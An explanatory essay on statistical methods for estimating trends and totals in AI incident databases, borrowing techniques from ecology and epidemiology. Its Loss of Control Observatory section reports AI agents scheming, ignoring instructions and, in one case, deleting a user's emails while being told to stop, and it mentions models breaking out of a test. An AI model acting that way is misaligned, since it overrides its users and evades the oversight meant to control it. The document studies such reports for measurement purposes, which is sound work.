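A full Frescalo analysis needs dozens of species per square, and most combinations of country and sector have too few AI incidents for that. But analysts of AI incidents can still borrow its use of many benchmarks to estimate effort. If one of ten common plants declines, the estimate of effort barely changes, whereas an analyst who used that plant as the only benchmark would get a false trend for every other species.

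### Testing the methods on simulated records

In *Statistics for citizen science*, Isaac, van Strien and colleagues (2014) simulated volunteers recording made-up species so that they could test the methods against known trends. They measured how often each method reported a trend in a species that hadn't changed, and how often it detected a real one. They repeated the tests under several kinds of change in the recording or in the wildlife, each of which has a counterpart in AI incident data.

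| What changes over time | How it can create a false trend | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| People make more visits | The raw count rises | More people submit articles |
| New visits favor certain places | A species that lives there appears to spread | Editors search one country's election coverage |
| Visits become shorter | Less obvious species appear to decline | Contributors skim headlines and skip the local press |
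| The species becomes easier to detect | It appears to increase | People learn to recognize a cloned voice |
| Other species decline | Its share of all records rises | Robotaxis become safer, so chatbot harms make up more of the total |

Most methods coped with a simple increase in recording. Each of the other changes made some methods fail, and every method was affected by at least one of them. Isaac and colleagues warned against simple methods, which gave biased trends or were unlikely to detect a real one. Frescalo and occupancy models, which use repeated searches to distinguish a species' absence from a failure to detect it, showed the most promise.

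This is encouraging for growth in the AIID's intake but less so for the rest. Any method based on benchmark species has particular trouble with a species that becomes easier to detect, because the benchmarks don't become easier to detect with it. New kinds of AI harm likewise become easier to detect as the public learns to recognize them.

### A benchmark for AI incidents

Suppose a database's entries for wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match rise from 100 to 150, and its entries for voice-cloning scams rise from 100 to 210. Wrongful arrests are the benchmark. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives

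(210 / 100) ÷ (150 / 100) = 2.1 / 1.5 = 1.4

so scams rose 1.4-fold relative to the benchmark. This equals the true growth in scams only if the number of wrongful arrests stayed the same and the recording probability rose by the same factor for both. The next table shows what the same entries would mean if one of these assumptions were wrong.

| Actual number of wrongful arrests | Recording of arrests | Recording of scams | Actual change in scams |
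|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | +40% |
| Up 50% | No change | No change | +110% |
| Down 25% | 2-fold | 2-fold | +5% |
| No change | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 0% |
| No change | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | −30% |

The entries are identical in every row, but the true change ranges from a doubling to a substantial fall. The correction replaces the assumption of constant recording with two assumptions that an analyst must still defend, though doing so is easier in some cases.

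Recording effort at the AIID affects some incidents more than others. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July, Atherton describes clusters of autonomous-vehicle incidents and previously reported chatbot harms alongside the Kosovo deepfakes, and attributes the clusters partly to what the editors had researched. If an analyst had used robotaxi crashes as the benchmark that quarter, a burst of work on vehicles would have made every other harm appear to decline.

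A benchmark's count must also be able to rise when reporting effort rises. If reporters already cover every fatal robotaxi crash, doubling the number of reporters can't add any entries, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that effort had stayed the same. Frescalo has a similar limit, because analysts can't detect an increase in effort from plants that botanists find in every square in every period.

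Small counts also make the ratio uncertain. With 100, 150, 100 and 210 entries, the ratio of 1.4 has a 95% interval of about 0.99 to 1.98 from chance alone, so the data are barely consistent with no change. With ten times as many entries, the interval would be about 1.25 to 1.56.

Using several benchmarks at least shows how much the result depends on which one is chosen. If scam entries grew 2.1-fold while entries for three plausible benchmarks grew 1.2-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold, scams rose by between 11% and 75% relative to the benchmarks.

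### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory has made the most developed use of a comparison series for AI incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which users show an AI system deceiving them or defying their instructions.

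In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the prototype. They looked for signs of *scheming*, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer didn't intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction, which means many of their incidents involve no secrecy. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user told it to stop.

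Their software collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, it found 3,391,950 such posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% as irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

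Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days with the last 32 to find out whether incidents increased only because posting increased.

| | Oct 12 to Nov 12, 2025 | Feb 9 to Mar 12, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents therefore grew 2.9-fold relative to posts that passed the first screen (4.9 / 1.7) and 3.9-fold relative to negative posts about AI. The team averaged daily ratios instead and got 2.9 and 3.5. If incidents had grown only as fast as posts that passed the first screen, the last period would have had about 112 incidents rather than 319.

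The team also fitted a regression to the daily counts for all five months. Before any correction, the daily growth coefficient was 0.013, or about 47% growth a month. Adding both comparison series to the model lowered it to 0.008, or about 27% a month, so the comparison series account for roughly two fifths of the coefficient.

These results make it unlikely that the rise came only from more people complaining about AI on X, because a larger user base or generally worsening opinions of AI would have raised the comparison series too. Chance is also a poor explanation. The estimated relative rise is 2.9-fold, and the true figure is probably between about 2 and 4, even allowing for bursts of incidents.

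Deduplication also keeps viral stories from inflating the count. The 112 posts about an agent called OpenClaw deleting a user's emails count as one incident. But deduplication can miss repeats. The team split a group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, though by their own description one post is a roundup of several agents' failures and two are later reports of events already in the group. An error of two or three incidents hardly matters among 698, but smaller groups got no manual review.

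### What the Observatory's ratios leave open

People used AI agents more during the five months, when OpenClaw and several models built for coding and other long tasks launched. Unlike a chatbot, which can only give bad advice about somebody's files, an agent with access to the files can delete them. Neither ratio corrects for the increase in use, because that would require dividing by how many hours agents were running, which the number of angry posts about AI in general doesn't measure.

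In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport argues that agents misbehave because they carry out plans written by a language model, whose output is plausible but unpredictable, and not because they have developed agendas of their own. If he is right, incidents could increase as people give agents more work, even if each hour of work is no riskier than before.

Users may also have started posting better evidence. A post with no transcript is supposed to score zero, however alarming the story. Every post in the first-screen series already has an image or a chat link, so if people generally posted more images, both counts would rise. But if they switched from posting memes to posting screenshots of their agent's commands, the incident count would rise and the comparison series would not. The team acknowledges this possibility and notes that the share of first-screen posts with credible evidence rose from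 0.2% to 0.6%.

These two changes could account for all of the increase that the comparison left unexplained. If agent use doubled and users became 45% more likely to include a convincing transcript, reported incidents would rise 2.9-fold relative to other posts with no change in how the agents behave.

The mix of people on X matters for the same reason. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Developers can recognize when an agent has exceeded its permissions and know how to document it. The Observatory would find more incidents if more developers joined X or began to discuss agents there. It would find fewer if they left for another network, even if other users complained about AI as much as before.

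The scoring threshold makes the count sensitive to all of this. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, so a slight improvement in the typical screenshot could move many posts from 4 to 5. The team guarded against one source of drift by using a single model to score posts from the whole period. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. This suggests that its scores are reasonable on average, but the sample is too small to show whether it scored posts from October and March by the same standard.

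Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could reflect a growing tendency to scheme, wider or heavier use of agents, or changes in reporting. They add that their method can't reliably track the tendency to scheme over time. Their data show that credible public reports of scheming grew about three times as fast as the surrounding discussion, not that AI is scheming five times as much.

### Why 306 was a record after 319

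In late August 2026 the Observatory announced that it had recorded 306 incidents in July, up 94% from 158 in June. News coverage included The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). AIM also recorded the news, but OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering more than 300 of the Observatory's incidents.

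But July didn't break the record by total or by daily rate. It had 306 incidents in 31 days, or 9.9 a day, compared with 319 in 32 days in February and March, or 10.0 a day. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the announcement, instead reports the record for the 30 days up to August 7, when the Observatory found 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, compared with the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

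So the record rate was about 8% above the March peak, a difference that chance could easily produce with counts of this size. July's rate was nearly double June's mainly because June's was so low, at 5.3 incidents a day. If that rise means misbehavior doubled, then the earlier fall means it halved over the spring. Agents may have improved during the spring, or posting about them may have become less of a novelty. The search could also have missed cases, because it relies on a list of product names, such as OpenClaw and its earlier names, that needs updating whenever a new agent becomes popular.

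Media attention probably contributed to the rise in July. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026), and Newport writes that stories of agents "going rogue" dominated technology news from then on. The Observatory's method excludes behavior in tests, so that incident itself shouldn't count. But a developer who had just read about it would be more likely to think an agent's disobedience was worth posting.

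The published totals show that reports were more frequent after the disclosure than in early July. The record period, July 9 to August 7, had 32 more incidents than July, so the first seven days of August must have had 32 more than the first eight days of July. Daily counts would show whether the increase began before July 21, in which case the disclosure can't have started it.

InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report, includes the Observatory's caveat that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems openly. But the press coverage repeated the incident counts without a comparison series, so readers couldn't tell whether July's incidents had grown faster than the discussion around them.

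Even the ratios used for the spring might mislead if calculated for July. After a famous break-in, many people post about rogue AI without a case of their own to report. If such commentary tripled the number of posts that passed the first screen while incidents doubled, the ratio would fall by a third. An analyst who treated the extra posts as extra reporting effort would conclude that agents had become better behaved, even though incidents had doubled.

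Eastern Eye also reports that the Observatory rated a growing share of cases as more severe, although most caused no significant harm. That share wouldn't change if people posted proportionally more cases of every kind, so its growth is somewhat better evidence of a real change than the total. It isn't conclusive, because people may be more likely to post a dramatic case when the subject is in the news.

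### A closer comparison

A better benchmark for the Observatory would be posts in which developers show an agent making an ordinary mistake, such as breaking a program while trying to fix it. The same people would post these, with the same kind of screenshot, and their number would grow with agent use. The Observatory's scoring model already labels mundane errors to exclude them, so the team could count the labeled posts that show an agent's transcript.

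If posts about ordinary mistakes had grown 3.5-fold between the first and last months, scheming-related incidents would have grown 1.4-fold relative to them (4.9 / 3.5). That rise would be much smaller than 2.9-fold and much harder to attribute to screenshots or a change in who uses X. If posts about ordinary mistakes had grown 6-fold, scheming-related incidents would have declined by 18% relative to them.

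The search would first need more terms, because a developer who posts about a routine bug may use none of the words on the Observatory's list. The benchmark would also change as agents improve. If agents make half as many ordinary mistakes per hour of work but disobey as often as before, disobedience will appear to double.

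## Estimating incidents that no database recorded

A comparison series can show how much reporting effort changed, but not how many incidents went unrecorded in either year. When two databases cover the same subject, their overlap can help estimate that number. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch carries a mark, they conclude that they marked about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

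### Two lists

Suppose database A has 300 incidents for some year, database B has 500, and 100 of these are in both. A therefore recorded 100 of B's 500 incidents, or 20%. If A recorded 20% of all other incidents too, there were 300 / 0.20 = 1,500 in total. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of matches, this is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

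A and B hold 700 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies another 800 that neither recorded.

The formula tends to give too high a figure when *m* is small, and it fails if *m* is zero. Most analysts prefer Chapman's version:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 1,492, with a 95% interval of about 1,281 to 1,703. When the lists are short, the estimate depends almost entirely on a few matches. For example, Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot self-harm cases and ended up with six individual cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in AIM. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are among the six, and 27 if none are.

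One advantage of the method for studying trends is that the analyst doesn't need to know how much effort goes into each database. If A hires more editors and records 40% of incidents instead of 20%, it will have 600 entries, 200 of which are also in B. The number of different incidents on the two lists rises from 700 to 900, but the estimate is still 600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500.

### Incidents that never reach the news

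Suppose that another 3,500 incidents occurred that could never have reached the news, such as loan refusals that no applicant connected with a faulty model. Both databases depend on the news, so their lists would not change. The estimate would still be about 1,500, with the same narrow interval, but the true total would be 5,000. The analyst would think the two databases had captured 47% of incidents when they had captured 14%.

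Refining the formula can't help, because the lists contain no trace of the missing incidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate records of failures by AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic papers and court records, and merged 115 duplicates to get 487 records. They warn that the duplicates can't reveal how many events nobody disclosed or found.

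Capture–recapture puts the total number of chatbot cases in 2025 at 27 at most, while an estimated 4 million chatbot conversations that year were harmful. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a harmful conversation is a different event from a death or an injury. But the overlap between news databases is almost useless for estimating how many harmful conversations take place.

This limit also affects trends. Suppose incidents stay at 5,000 but reporters take more interest, so the number that could reach a database doubles from 1,500 to 3,000. A would have 600 entries and B 1,000, with 200 in common, and the estimate would rise to 3,000. If reporters instead lost interest and only 750 incidents could reach a database, the estimate would fall from 1,500 to 750. Capture–recapture can correct for changes in how many news reports the databases pick up, but not for changes in which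 incidents become news.

### Databases that read the same press

The formula assumes that an incident in A is as likely to be in B as any other incident. This is doubtful for AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources. The OECD describes AIM's sources as reputable international news outlets, and the AIID also relies heavily on major newspapers. Both databases will therefore probably include a story that all these outlets carry and miss one that appears only in a provincial paper.

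Suppose that 400 incidents get heavy coverage and 1,600 get little. Two databases, compiled independently, each record half of the first group and 5% of the second.

| | Incidents | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy coverage | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Little coverage | 1,600 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 280 | 280 | 104 | 754 |

The pooled estimate misses more than 60% of the incidents, because most of the matches come from the small group that everybody reports. Estimating each group separately gives the right total, but the second estimate depends on just four matches, and one more would reduce it to 1,280. The analyst would also need to sort incidents by how newsworthy they were, and the number of articles is only a rough guide to that.

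One database can also copy from another. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of the 657 incidents that the AIID held in May 2024. If A had copied 40 of the 100 matches in the first example from B, it would have found only 260 incidents by itself, 60 of them also in B, and the estimate would be 2,167 instead of 1,500. Epidemiologists have the same problem when one clinic refers patients to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed that such referrals can seriously bias the standard models.

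The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when databases cover different sources. If A's contributors read English and B's read Portuguese, few incidents will appear in both databases. With no matches, Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 150,800 from lists of 300 and 500 incidents.

A list compiled without the press would help most. AI companies could supply one from their complaints and bug reports, but McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they don't, because a company that records harm its product caused may have to hand the record to somebody suing it. McGregor, who founded the AIID, expected companies and governments to build databases alongside it, but writes that after eight years this hasn't happened as hoped. Governments find it easier to collect data on security flaws than data that would expose powerful firms to lawsuits,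 so McGregor advises them to start with AI security incidents. A government list would then give analysts a second source for security incidents, but not for other types.

### Matching records across databases

Someone must also decide which entries describe the same event. Missing 20 of the 100 true matches would raise the estimate from 1,500 to 1,875, while counting 20 false matches in addition to the 100 true ones would lower it to 1,250.

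No published study seems to report how many incidents the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM have in common. Li and colleagues merged the first two but reported only the combined set. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues came closest in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), where they merged all three to compare incidents with company filings. Their merged set has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM. A merged incident keeps its AIID or AIAAIC identifier, so the 6,129 should be the incidents that only AIM has.

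That breakdown doesn't show how many incidents AIM shares with the other two databases, and the estimate depends on that number. If *x* of the 2,872 are also in AIM, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 2,872 × (6,129 + *x*) / *x*.

| Incidents that AIM shares with the other two | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 |

Even with a correct value of *x*, matching errors would affect the estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that share an article or an AIID number. They then found records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which described the same incident. But databases may date the same incident differently. Where the team knew both when a harm began and the date a database listed it under, the typical gap was 117 days. The model may therefore never have compared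 some records of the same incident. The team also told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. That rule suits a catalog, but every missed match raises a capture–recapture estimate of the total.

Differences in definition have a similar effect. AIAAIC also collects controversies, and Agarwal and Nene point out that its entry on journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions doesn't fit the OECD's definition of an incident. The registry by Kumar and colleagues differs more from the AIID, because 285 of its 487 records are reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, only five of which caused harm. Many of these could never match an AIID entry. If 200 of B's 500 entries were events that A's editors would always reject, the right estimate would be 300 × 300 / 100 = 900, not 1,500. Allmendinger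 and colleagues reduced this problem by first discarding AIM events in which no harm occurred.

### Three or more lists

With only two lists, nobody can tell from the data whether they are independent. A third list allows a partial check. Suppose databases A, B and C hold 910 different incidents between them:

| | In A and B | In A only | In B only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 40 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
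| Not in C | 60 | 120 | 250 | ? |

The top row is complete, because C lists every incident in it. If A and B were independent in that row, the products of the opposite cells would be equal. But 40 × 300 is three times 40 × 100, so incidents in A are more likely to be in B as well. If the same factor of three applies to incidents that are not in C, then 60 × ? = 3 × 120 × 250, so the missing number is 1,500 and the total is 2,410.

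A *log-linear model* does this more generally. It describes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms, with one term for each list and one for each pair of lists that tend to record the same incidents:

log(count) = *u* + *u*_A + *u*_B + *u*_C + *u*_AB + *u*_AC + *u*_BC

Each term applies only to cells for incidents that appear on every list the term names, so the cell for incidents on no list contains only *u*. Leaving out the three pair terms assumes full independence between the lists and gives an estimated total of about 1,500 from the same table. That model fits these data badly, so most analysts would reject it. Jones and colleagues warn that, in practice, several models can fit about equally well and still give very different totals.

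The full model also assumes that A and B are linked equally strongly inside and outside C, which the data can't test. If the true factor outside C were 6 instead of 3, the databases would have missed 3,000 incidents instead of 1,500. A third database also doesn't help estimate harms that never reach the news, because they would all belong in the empty cell.

### Counting the dead in Peru

Human-rights researchers have used capture–recapture to estimate deaths in wars. Their best-known estimate is for Peru, where the Maoist guerrillas of the Shining Path fought the state from 1980 to 2000. Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003) made it for the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in *How Many Peruvians Have Died?* They matched victims across lists from the commission, the national ombudsman and human-rights organizations. The lists documented about 24,000 deaths, and from them they estimated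 a total of 69,280 (95% interval 61,007 to 77,552). They attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path and 30% to the state.

The estimate was weakest in how it divided deaths between perpetrators. Organizations other than the commission had mostly recorded killings by the state, so few victims of the Shining Path were on more than one list. The team therefore estimated the Shining Path's killings by subtracting its estimate of the state's killings from its estimate of the combined total.

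Rendon (2019), in *Capturing correctly*, rejected this indirect method and estimated about 48,000 deaths, attributing more of them to the state than to the Shining Path. Two members of the original team, Manrique-Vallier and Ball, published a rebuttal. They and Sulmont also reanalyzed the data in 2019, using another large register of victims. They reported a conservative estimate of 58,234 deaths and a more liberal one of 65,958, and again found that the Shining Path had killed more people than the state had.

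All of these estimates are at least twice the documented count, so the lists clearly missed many deaths. But experts who worked from much the same names produced estimates that differed by more than 20,000 deaths, and they disagreed about which side killed more. They also had advantages that analysts of AI incidents lack, since a death is easier to define than an AI incident and victims have names that can be matched across lists.

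### Occupancy models

An *occupancy model* estimates only where something occurs, not how often, so it doesn't require matching individual incidents. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) introduced the standard version in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*. Observers visit each site several times and record 1 if they find the species and 0 if they don't. If they find it on the second and fourth of four visits, the site's *detection history* is 0101.

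Let *ψ* be the share of sites where the species is present and *p* the chance of finding it on one visit to such a site. The probability of the history 0101 is

*ψ* × (1 − *p*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *p*

A history of 0000 can come about in two ways. Either the species was there and the observers missed it four times, or it was absent:

*ψ*(1 − *p*)⁴ + (1 − *ψ*)

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for all the sites, and the analyst picks the *ψ* and *p* that maximize it.

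One visit per site would not be enough to show how widespread a species is. If observers found it at 18% of sites, it could be present at 60% of them with a detection chance of 0.3, or at 30% with a detection chance of 0.6. Repeated visits separate the two explanations, because sites with at least one find show how often observers miss the species when it is present. Suppose the species occupies 480 of 800 sites (60%) in both of two years, observers search each site four times a year, and the chance of detection per search rises from 0.3 in the first year to 0.5 in the second.

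| Searches that found the species | Sites, year 1 | Sites, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 435 | 350 |
| One | 198 | 120 |
| Two | 127 | 180 |
| Three | 36 | 120 |
| Four | 4 | 30 |

Observers search each site four times a year. They find the species at 46% of sites in the first year and 56% in the second, so it appears to spread even though the share of sites it occupies hasn't changed. But the average number of finds at sites with at least one find rises from 1.6 to 2.1, which suggests that detection improved. If each search of an occupied site has a 0.3 chance of finding the species in the first year, four searches reveal 76% of occupied sites, and the estimated share of sites occupied is 46% / 0.76, or about 60%. If the chance rises to 0.5 in the second year, four searches reveal 94%, and the estimate is 56% / 0.94, also about 60%.

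MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on volunteers' records of frogs and toads from 32 wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers had found American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated the true share at 49%. For spring peepers, loud frogs that are hard to miss, the model raised the share only from 83% to 85%. In simulations, the estimates were generally unbiased when the chance of detection was above 0.3. When it is much lower, most occupied sites have no detections, so the model has little data to use.

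### Countries and sectors as sites

For AI incidents, a site could be one sector in one country, such as banking in Kenya, so 40 countries and 20 sectors would make 800 sites. A visit could be one month's search of one source. The model would estimate the share of sites where a given type of incident, such as a discriminatory credit score, occurred at least once during the year.

The AIID can't currently supply the data because it doesn't record searches that found nothing. AIM comes closer because it processes the news daily, but it can only search countries whose press its news service covers. For other countries, an analyst should record a missing visit, which the model allows for, rather than a zero.

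A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes a site's status doesn't change between visits. A toad that lives in a pond in April is usually still there in May, but an incident is a single event. Suppose 60% of sites have exactly one incident during the year, each incident is in the news for only one month, and a search that month has a 50% chance of finding it. Four monthly searches, one of which falls in the right month, would produce finds at 30% of sites and never more than one per site. An analyst who fitted the standard model would attribute the lack of repeat finds to very poor detection and conclude that every site had had an incident.

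The assumption biases the estimate less if old articles remain searchable. If the incident happens at a random point in the year and each later search has a 50% chance of finding it, the model gives 58%, close to the true 60%. Analysts could also search several sources for the same period, such as newspapers, court records and a regulator's files, so that the status can't change between searches. But these sources have to be independent. Four newspapers that print the same agency story will all report an incident or all miss it, so the model will estimate that detection is nearly perfect and, in the example, put occupancy at 30%.

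Harms that recur every month, such as voice-cloning scams, suit the model better, but then a rise in *p* is hard to interpret. If a search has a 10% chance of finding any given scam, an increase from three scams to seven in a place would raise *p*, the chance of finding at least one, from 27% to 52% with no improvement in searching. The model's estimate of the share of places with scams would correctly stay at 60%, and a reader who took that to mean the problem was stable would miss the increase.

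The standard model also assumes that nobody records an incident at a site where none occurred. That assumption won't hold here, because the AIID accepts allegations and AIM's software sometimes misclassifies an article. If each search of the 320 empty sites has a 5% chance of a false find, four searches will produce at least one at 59 of them. If each search has a 30% chance of detecting a real incident, these false finds raise estimated occupancy from 60% to 74%. More searches make the problem worse, and twelve would produce a false find at 46% of the empty sites.

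*Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) extended the model to allow for false finds. The extended model has two mirror-image solutions that fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that searchers are more likely to find a real case than to report a false one. Later versions use a set of confirmed finds to estimate how often the others are wrong. A court ruling or a regulator's investigation could confirm an AI incident, but few entries in the AIID have either.

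## Correcting for incidents recorded late

Capture–recapture treats each year's list of incidents as complete, but databases keep adding incidents from past years. The *reporting delay* is the time between an incident and its entry in a database. This delay causes the most recent months to be undercounted, so the count can fall at the end of a series even when the actual number of incidents is steady.

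Suppose that 100 incidents from every quarter eventually reach a database. Editors enter 50 of them by the end of the quarter in which they happen, 75 by the end of the next quarter, 90 by the end of the third and all 100 by the end of the fourth. At the end of a quarter, an analyst looking at the latest four quarters sees 100, 90, 75 and 50, so incidents appear to have halved in less than a year. With the same delays, if the true numbers were 100, 110, 120 and 130, the analyst would see 100, 99, 90 and 65, and growth of 30% would look like a fall of 35%.

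The AIID's records follow this pattern. Of the incidents Atherton lists as added between May and July 2026, 28 are dated May, 13 June and 15 July. Eight of the May incidents come from the search of Kosovo's press, but the remaining 20 still exceed the count for either later month. Atherton notes that the editors processed several AI-agent incidents from around the end of July too late to include them in this list.

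Cyberattack researchers have dealt with late reporting for longer. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) warns that delays make attacks falsely appear to have declined in recent years. Sangari and Stransky (2021) found that an event can take up to ten years to enter the proprietary database of the risk-modeling firm AIR Worldwide. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can know yet how long the slowest chatbot harms take to surface.

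### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists use a *reporting triangle* to correct recent case counts, and insurers use one to estimate claims they haven't received yet. Each row is a period in which incidents happened, and each column shows how many of them the database held a given time later. The cells in the lower right are empty because their dates are still in the future.

| Incidents from | By end of 1st quarter | By end of 2nd | By end of 3rd | By end of 4th |
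|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Quarter 2 | 50 | 75 | 90 | |
| Quarter 3 | 50 | 75 | | |
| Quarter 4 | 50 | | | |

The analyst first works out how much a count typically grows from one column to the next. Real rows differ, so the analyst adds up all the rows that have both columns. If *C*ᵢ,ₖ is the number of incidents from quarter *i* in the database by the end of their *k*th quarter, the growth factor is

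*f*ₖ = (sum of *C*ᵢ,ₖ₊₁) / (sum of *C*ᵢ,ₖ)

In the example, the factors are 1.5 (225/150), 1.2 (180/150) and 1.11 (100/90). A quarter's completeness is 1 divided by the product of the factors it has yet to go through. For the latest quarter this is 1 / (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11), or 50%. The last step is

eventual entries = entries so far / completeness

which gives 50/0.5, 75/0.75 and 90/0.9, or 100 each time.

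The newest estimate is also the noisiest. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 through chance alone, and dividing the count by 0.5 to correct for late reports doubles that variation to about 14. The corrected total still leaves out incidents that never reach the database.

### When delays change

The triangle gives accurate estimates only if editors enter new incidents as quickly as they entered old ones. Suppose 100 incidents occur each quarter, and editors normally enter 50 of them by the end of the quarter. If the database hires more editors and they enter 75, an analyst who still assumes 50% completeness will estimate 75/0.5 = 150 incidents, a false rise of 50%. If some editors leave and the remaining editors enter only 25, the estimate will be 50, a false decline of 50%.

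A count of 75 could also mean that incidents had risen to 150. The analyst can tell the difference by waiting three months. The count for that quarter will then be about 112 if incidents rose and the schedule stayed the same, but at most 100 if the editors only got faster.

Delays that depend on severity distort the mix of incidents as well as the total. Suppose 20 of each quarter's 100 incidents are fatal, and by the end of the quarter the database has recorded 90% of the fatal incidents but only 40% of the others. It then holds 18 fatal incidents and 32 others, or 50% of the total. Fatal incidents make up 36% of these entries instead of 20%, so incidents seem to have become more serious. If fatal incidents then double to 40 a quarter and the others stay at 80, the database holds 36 + 32 = 68 entries at the end of the quarter. Dividing by the earlier 50% gives 136 incidents, but correcting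 each group separately gives the true number, 36/0.9 + 32/0.4 = 120.

AI incidents need this kind of separation too, though severe harms may take longer to be recorded. Of the 27 scams and impersonations that Atherton lists for May to July, 11 happened in those three months. Of the 11 entries grouped under chatbots and risks of self-harm or violence, only one did, and nine date from before 2026. Some of this gap arose because the editors went back over chatbot harms that the press had already reported. Even so, a drop in the latest chatbot cases should not be treated as a real decline until the database has had time to catch up. In cybersecurity, *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* found that delays differ between industries, so a single triangle for all industries would be wrong there too.

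### How late discovery creates a false increase

Ecologists who study introduced species usually know when somebody first found a species, such as a foreign crab in a bay, but not when it arrived. Christopher Costello and Andrew Solow showed in 2003 that discoveries can accelerate even if new species arrive at a constant rate and people search equally hard every year.

Suppose ten species arrive each year, and each undiscovered species has a 10% chance of discovery per year. In the first year people find one species on average. In the second year they can find the ten new arrivals and the nine they missed, so the average is 1.9. It reaches 4.1 in the fifth year and 6.5 in the tenth as undiscovered species accumulate, and eventually levels off at ten.

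Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the Rate of Species Introductions from the Discovery Record*, turned this into a method for estimating arrivals. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation*, a later study that builds on the model, writes it as follows. If *μ*ₛ species arrive in year *s*, the expected number of discoveries in year *t* is

*λ*ₜ = *μ*₁*p*₁ₜ + *μ*₂*p*₂ₜ + … + *μ*ₜ*p*ₜₜ

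Here *p*ₛₜ is the chance that people first find a species from year *s* in year *t*. They must miss it every year until then, so

*p*ₛₜ = (1 − *π*ₛ) × (1 − *π*ₛ₊₁) × … × (1 − *π*ₜ₋₁) × *π*ₜ

where *π*ₜ is the chance of finding an undiscovered species in year *t*. The analyst looks for the arrival rates and discovery chances that make the actual record most likely.

In their best-known example, Solow and Costello applied their method to introduced species in the San Francisco estuary between 1850 and 1995. The record contains 140 discoveries, including 25 in the first fifty years and 83 in the last fifty. Discoveries could have accelerated without any growth in arrivals, but Solow and Costello estimated that arrivals rose almost eightfold, from 0.3 a year in 1850 to 2.3 a year in 1995.

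That estimate is uncertain. The documentation of *alien*, a software package for this kind of analysis, refits the model to the same data and gets a similar rise of about 1.4% a year. But the growth coefficient is 0.014 and its standard error is 1.8, over a hundred times larger. The intercept has the same standard error, which suggests that the standard errors were not calculated properly and may not measure the real uncertainty. Even so, the two processes in the model are hard to separate using one number per year, because either more arrivals or better searching can produce a rise.

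Independent information about search effort helps separate changes in species arrivals from changes in searching. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* also compiled 512,736 first records of native insect species by country. Most native species were there all along, so a surge in their first records mainly reflects more searching. This makes the native records a natural comparison for first records of non-native insects.

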